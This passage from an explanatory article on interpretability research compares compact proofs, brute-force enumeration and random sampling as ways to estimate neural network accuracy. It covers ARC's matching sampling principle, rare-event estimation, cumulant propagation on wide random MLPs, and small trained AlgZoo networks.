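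The proof's larger advantage is that it covers inputs the sample rarely includes. A uniform sample estimates accuracy only on uniformly distributed inputs. Gross and colleagues can reweight the groups of inputs in their proofs to get a bound for any other distribution over valid sequences, including one chosen by an adversary. For example, a sample of 73,000 contains only about ten sequences made up entirely of the tokens below 7, which the Max-of-4 networks copy unreliably. If users sent only such sequences, the network might often be wrong, and the sample's 99.92% estimate would not apply. A proof's results for those groups would be a warning, although its bound for them might be too low to be useful for anything else.

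### The case for brute force as the baseline

Compact proofs are meant to grade explanations, so the zero point of the scale should be a valid proof that uses no explanation. Brute force provides such a proof, but random sampling doesn't. Correct answers on 73,000 sampled sequences prove only that the network gets at least 73,000 of the 16.8 million sequences right, which is 0.4%. Because the sample is random, the network very likely performs similarly on the other sequences, but sampling gives no reason why it should get them right. A compact proof has to supply such a reason, and the compression ratio measures how much checking the reason makes unnecessary.

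Brute force is also exact, needs no source of randomness, and finds every failure. On an average Max-of-4 network, it lists all 13,000 or so sequences the network gets wrong, while a random sample of 73,000 sequences would contain about 58 of them.

Sampling takes more runs than brute force to support a claim that a network never fails. Ruling out even one wrong sequence among 16.8 million, with the same confidence as before, would take about 232 million random runs, 14 times as many as brute force. Sampling also makes little sense when there are few inputs. The networks that multiply permutations in S5 have 14,400 possible inputs, and the network that adds modulo 59 has 3,481. A sample of 73,000 would be about 5 times the first number and 21 times the second, so brute force is both the practical and the theoretical alternative to a proof for these networks.

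With long inputs, brute-force enumeration is still a well-defined zero point, but it is no longer a practical alternative. A ratio of 2¹¹⁹ on Max-of-20 measures how much enumeration the argument about pure sequences replaces, but no one would have done that enumeration otherwise.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses random sampling as its baseline. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, about estimates derived from a network's structure, without a guarantee. The paper compares methods by mean squared error, the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value. If the output of a single random run has variance *V*, the average of *N* runs has a mean squared error of *V*/*N*. For a network with 99.92% accuracy, *V* is about 0.0008, so an estimate from 73,000 runs is typically off by 0.0001.

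According to the principle, every network design has an estimator that takes in the weights, a string of advice about the network's structure and a tolerance *ε*. For any weights, some suitable advice exists with which the estimator meets three conditions:

- it takes at most about as long as 1/*ε*² runs of the network;
- its mean squared error is at most *ε*²*V*, the same as for 1/*ε*² random runs;
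- it is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, a mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC illustrates this with the task of estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. If 520 of 1,000 randomly picked numbers score +1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might start from the assumption that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are independent. The 1,000 known scores then add 40 to the total and the rest are expected to add zero, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or practically zero. If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average is only about 0.00003 in size, so the mechanistic estimate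 is much closer.

The estimator may choose at random which cases to check, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from the results. It handles unchecked cases much as a partial brute-force proof does, but uses a best guess for them instead of assuming the worst.

### What the advice is for

ARC illustrates the need for advice with a circuit that takes 100 bits as input. A simple calculation that treats the inputs to each gate as independent gives a 50% probability that the circuit outputs 1, but the true probability is 49%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference, whereas a mechanistic estimator has to find a reason for it.

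The estimate may be wrong because several gates read the same bit. For example, the circuit "(*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃)" outputs 1 for an eighth of its inputs, but treating the two halves as independent gives a sixteenth. If the advice identifies the shared bit, the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output and that, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 settings give a 1. Nothing explains that percentage, so the advice only identifies the 10 bits, and the estimator checks all 1,024 settings. The advice reduces an impossible enumeration to a short one, much as the argument about pure sequences does for Max-of-K.

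This second circuit also shows why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. With time for 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the settings and count the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its mean squared error is about 1/8,000, compared with about 1/2,000 for 512 random runs. The improvement is small because most of what can be learned about this circuit is random. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

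To prevent the advice from simply stating the answer, ARC splits the input into two parts, *c* and *x*. The estimator has to give the average output over all *x* for a randomly chosen *c*, and its error is averaged over *c*. The advice can't be much longer than the list of weights, so if *c* is long, the advice can't hold a separate answer for each value of *c*.

On its own, the principle would guarantee only that useful advice exists. A stronger version incorporates ARC's proposal to watch the network during training, and requires an algorithm that writes the advice in about the time that training takes.

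The estimator doesn't check the advice. ARC considers this acceptable when the advice comes from a known process that observed the training, because the accuracy guarantee then covers the whole procedure. ARC estimates that requiring the estimator to verify its advice would multiply its running time by the number of weights. Wrong advice can make the estimate too high or too low, whereas a wrong interpretation can only lower a compact proof's bound.

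The principle is still a bold conjecture. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

### Rare events

Structure could save the most when the event of interest is very rare. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

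10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million runs in total, roughly 300 billion times fewer.

The figure of 3 million is an order-of-magnitude estimate. A one-in-a-million condition occurs once on average in a million runs, and more than a third of samples of that size contain no cases. Estimating each probability to within 10% would take about 100 million runs per condition, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

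Whether the conditions are independent matters much more. If the same inputs triggered all three, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹². The 3 million runs measure each condition separately, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake unless someone also checked how often the conditions occur together. A worst-case bound would avoid the mistake, but it could show only that the probability is at most one in a million.

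Experiments on trained language models have so far favoured cleverer sampling. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on transformers with one to four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a particular token, such as "tree", would get the highest output score. These probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

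The best method based on the network's internals split each of *n* sampled sets of output scores into two parts. Assuming the parts are independent, it combined every first part with every second part to produce *n*² artificial examples. This method beat plain random sampling, but importance sampling, which used gradients to find the input tokens most likely to produce the event, beat both. The method based on internals used only the last layer, so the experiment was a weak test of what a fuller understanding of the network could do.

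### Wide random networks

The clearest improvement over sampling so far is on untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The task is to estimate the average output of a given network, knowing its weights, when the inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

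Cumulant propagation calculates how the distribution of neurons' values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the neurons' values, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one.

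Each layer takes two steps. The first multiplies by a weight matrix, and simple formulas describe exactly how this changes the cumulants. The second applies ReLU, whose effect is harder to calculate, so the method approximates it. For example, if a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its output after ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The approximation works well in a wide network because each neuron adds up many weakly related values, and such sums are close to Gaussian.

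The user chooses *K*, the highest order of cumulant to track. On a network of width *n* with a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once required special treatment to get this result, because a neuron's variance is much larger than its covariance with other neurons. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

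Sampling needs about 1/*ε*² runs to reach a mean squared error of *ε*², and each run takes about *n*² steps, for a total of O(*n*²/*ε*²) steps. The best version of cumulant propagation takes O(*n*/*ε*²) steps, fewer by a factor of *n*. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, an error target of at most about 1/*n*², and polynomials in place of ReLU.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion random runs to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had around a thousandth of sampling's error for the same number of FLOPs. With four, their error was about 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's. They also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, but it improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 10 at most.

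Tracking cumulants loses its advantage over sampling in deep or narrow networks. Its error grows roughly as the number of layers to the power *K*, while sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. At eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling with the same amount of computation. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can increase the error.

FLOP counts also overstate the method's efficiency, because they leave out repeated work that the current program does but a better one could avoid. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized it for the hardware. The verifier for permutation networks similarly had a much smaller advantage in running time than in operation count.

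Cumulant propagation does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in the four-layer networks with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Using as many FLOPs as 5,695 random runs, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. A random sample of that size would almost always contain no such cases. Cumulant propagation outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller.

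These results don't test whether explanations can beat sampling, because a random network has no learned behaviour to explain. The method relies on the network's lack of structure and uses no advice. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only low-order ones would miss them. ARC suspects advice could identify the ones to track, with an update after each training step, but it has not yet worked out how.

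### Small trained networks

The AlgZoo networks, which have learned a task, are a harder test. For the three that find the second-largest number in a list, ARC has also compared its explanations with sampling, by the error of the resulting estimate for a given amount of computation:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Much more efficient |
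| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate yet |

For the network with 10 weights, the wedge-by-wedge check takes a few operations and gives the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match that precision. ARC could make its estimate almost exact with slightly more arithmetic.

For the network with 32 weights, ARC produced two estimates, which use different approximate symmetries and different amounts of computation. ARC found that the approach roughly matches sampling.

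Random sampling is a hard baseline to beat for the 432-weight network, which ARC only partly understands, because running the network takes so little compute. One run takes about 6,000 operations by a hand count, so 10,000 runs take about 60 million, which an ordinary processor finishes in well under a second. The resulting estimate is typically within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy.

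A fair comparison has to cover many networks, since an estimate for one network can be close by luck. A program that always answers "100%" is off by only 0.08 percentage points on an average Max-of-4 network, and random sampling would need about 1,250 runs to do as well. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to a network's weights to change its accuracy substantially, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Training new networks from different random starting points would be a better test but would take more compute.

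ARC's open challenge for the network with 432 weights is to find a mechanistic method that matches random sampling at equal computation. ARC would regard success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, as a major research breakthrough.
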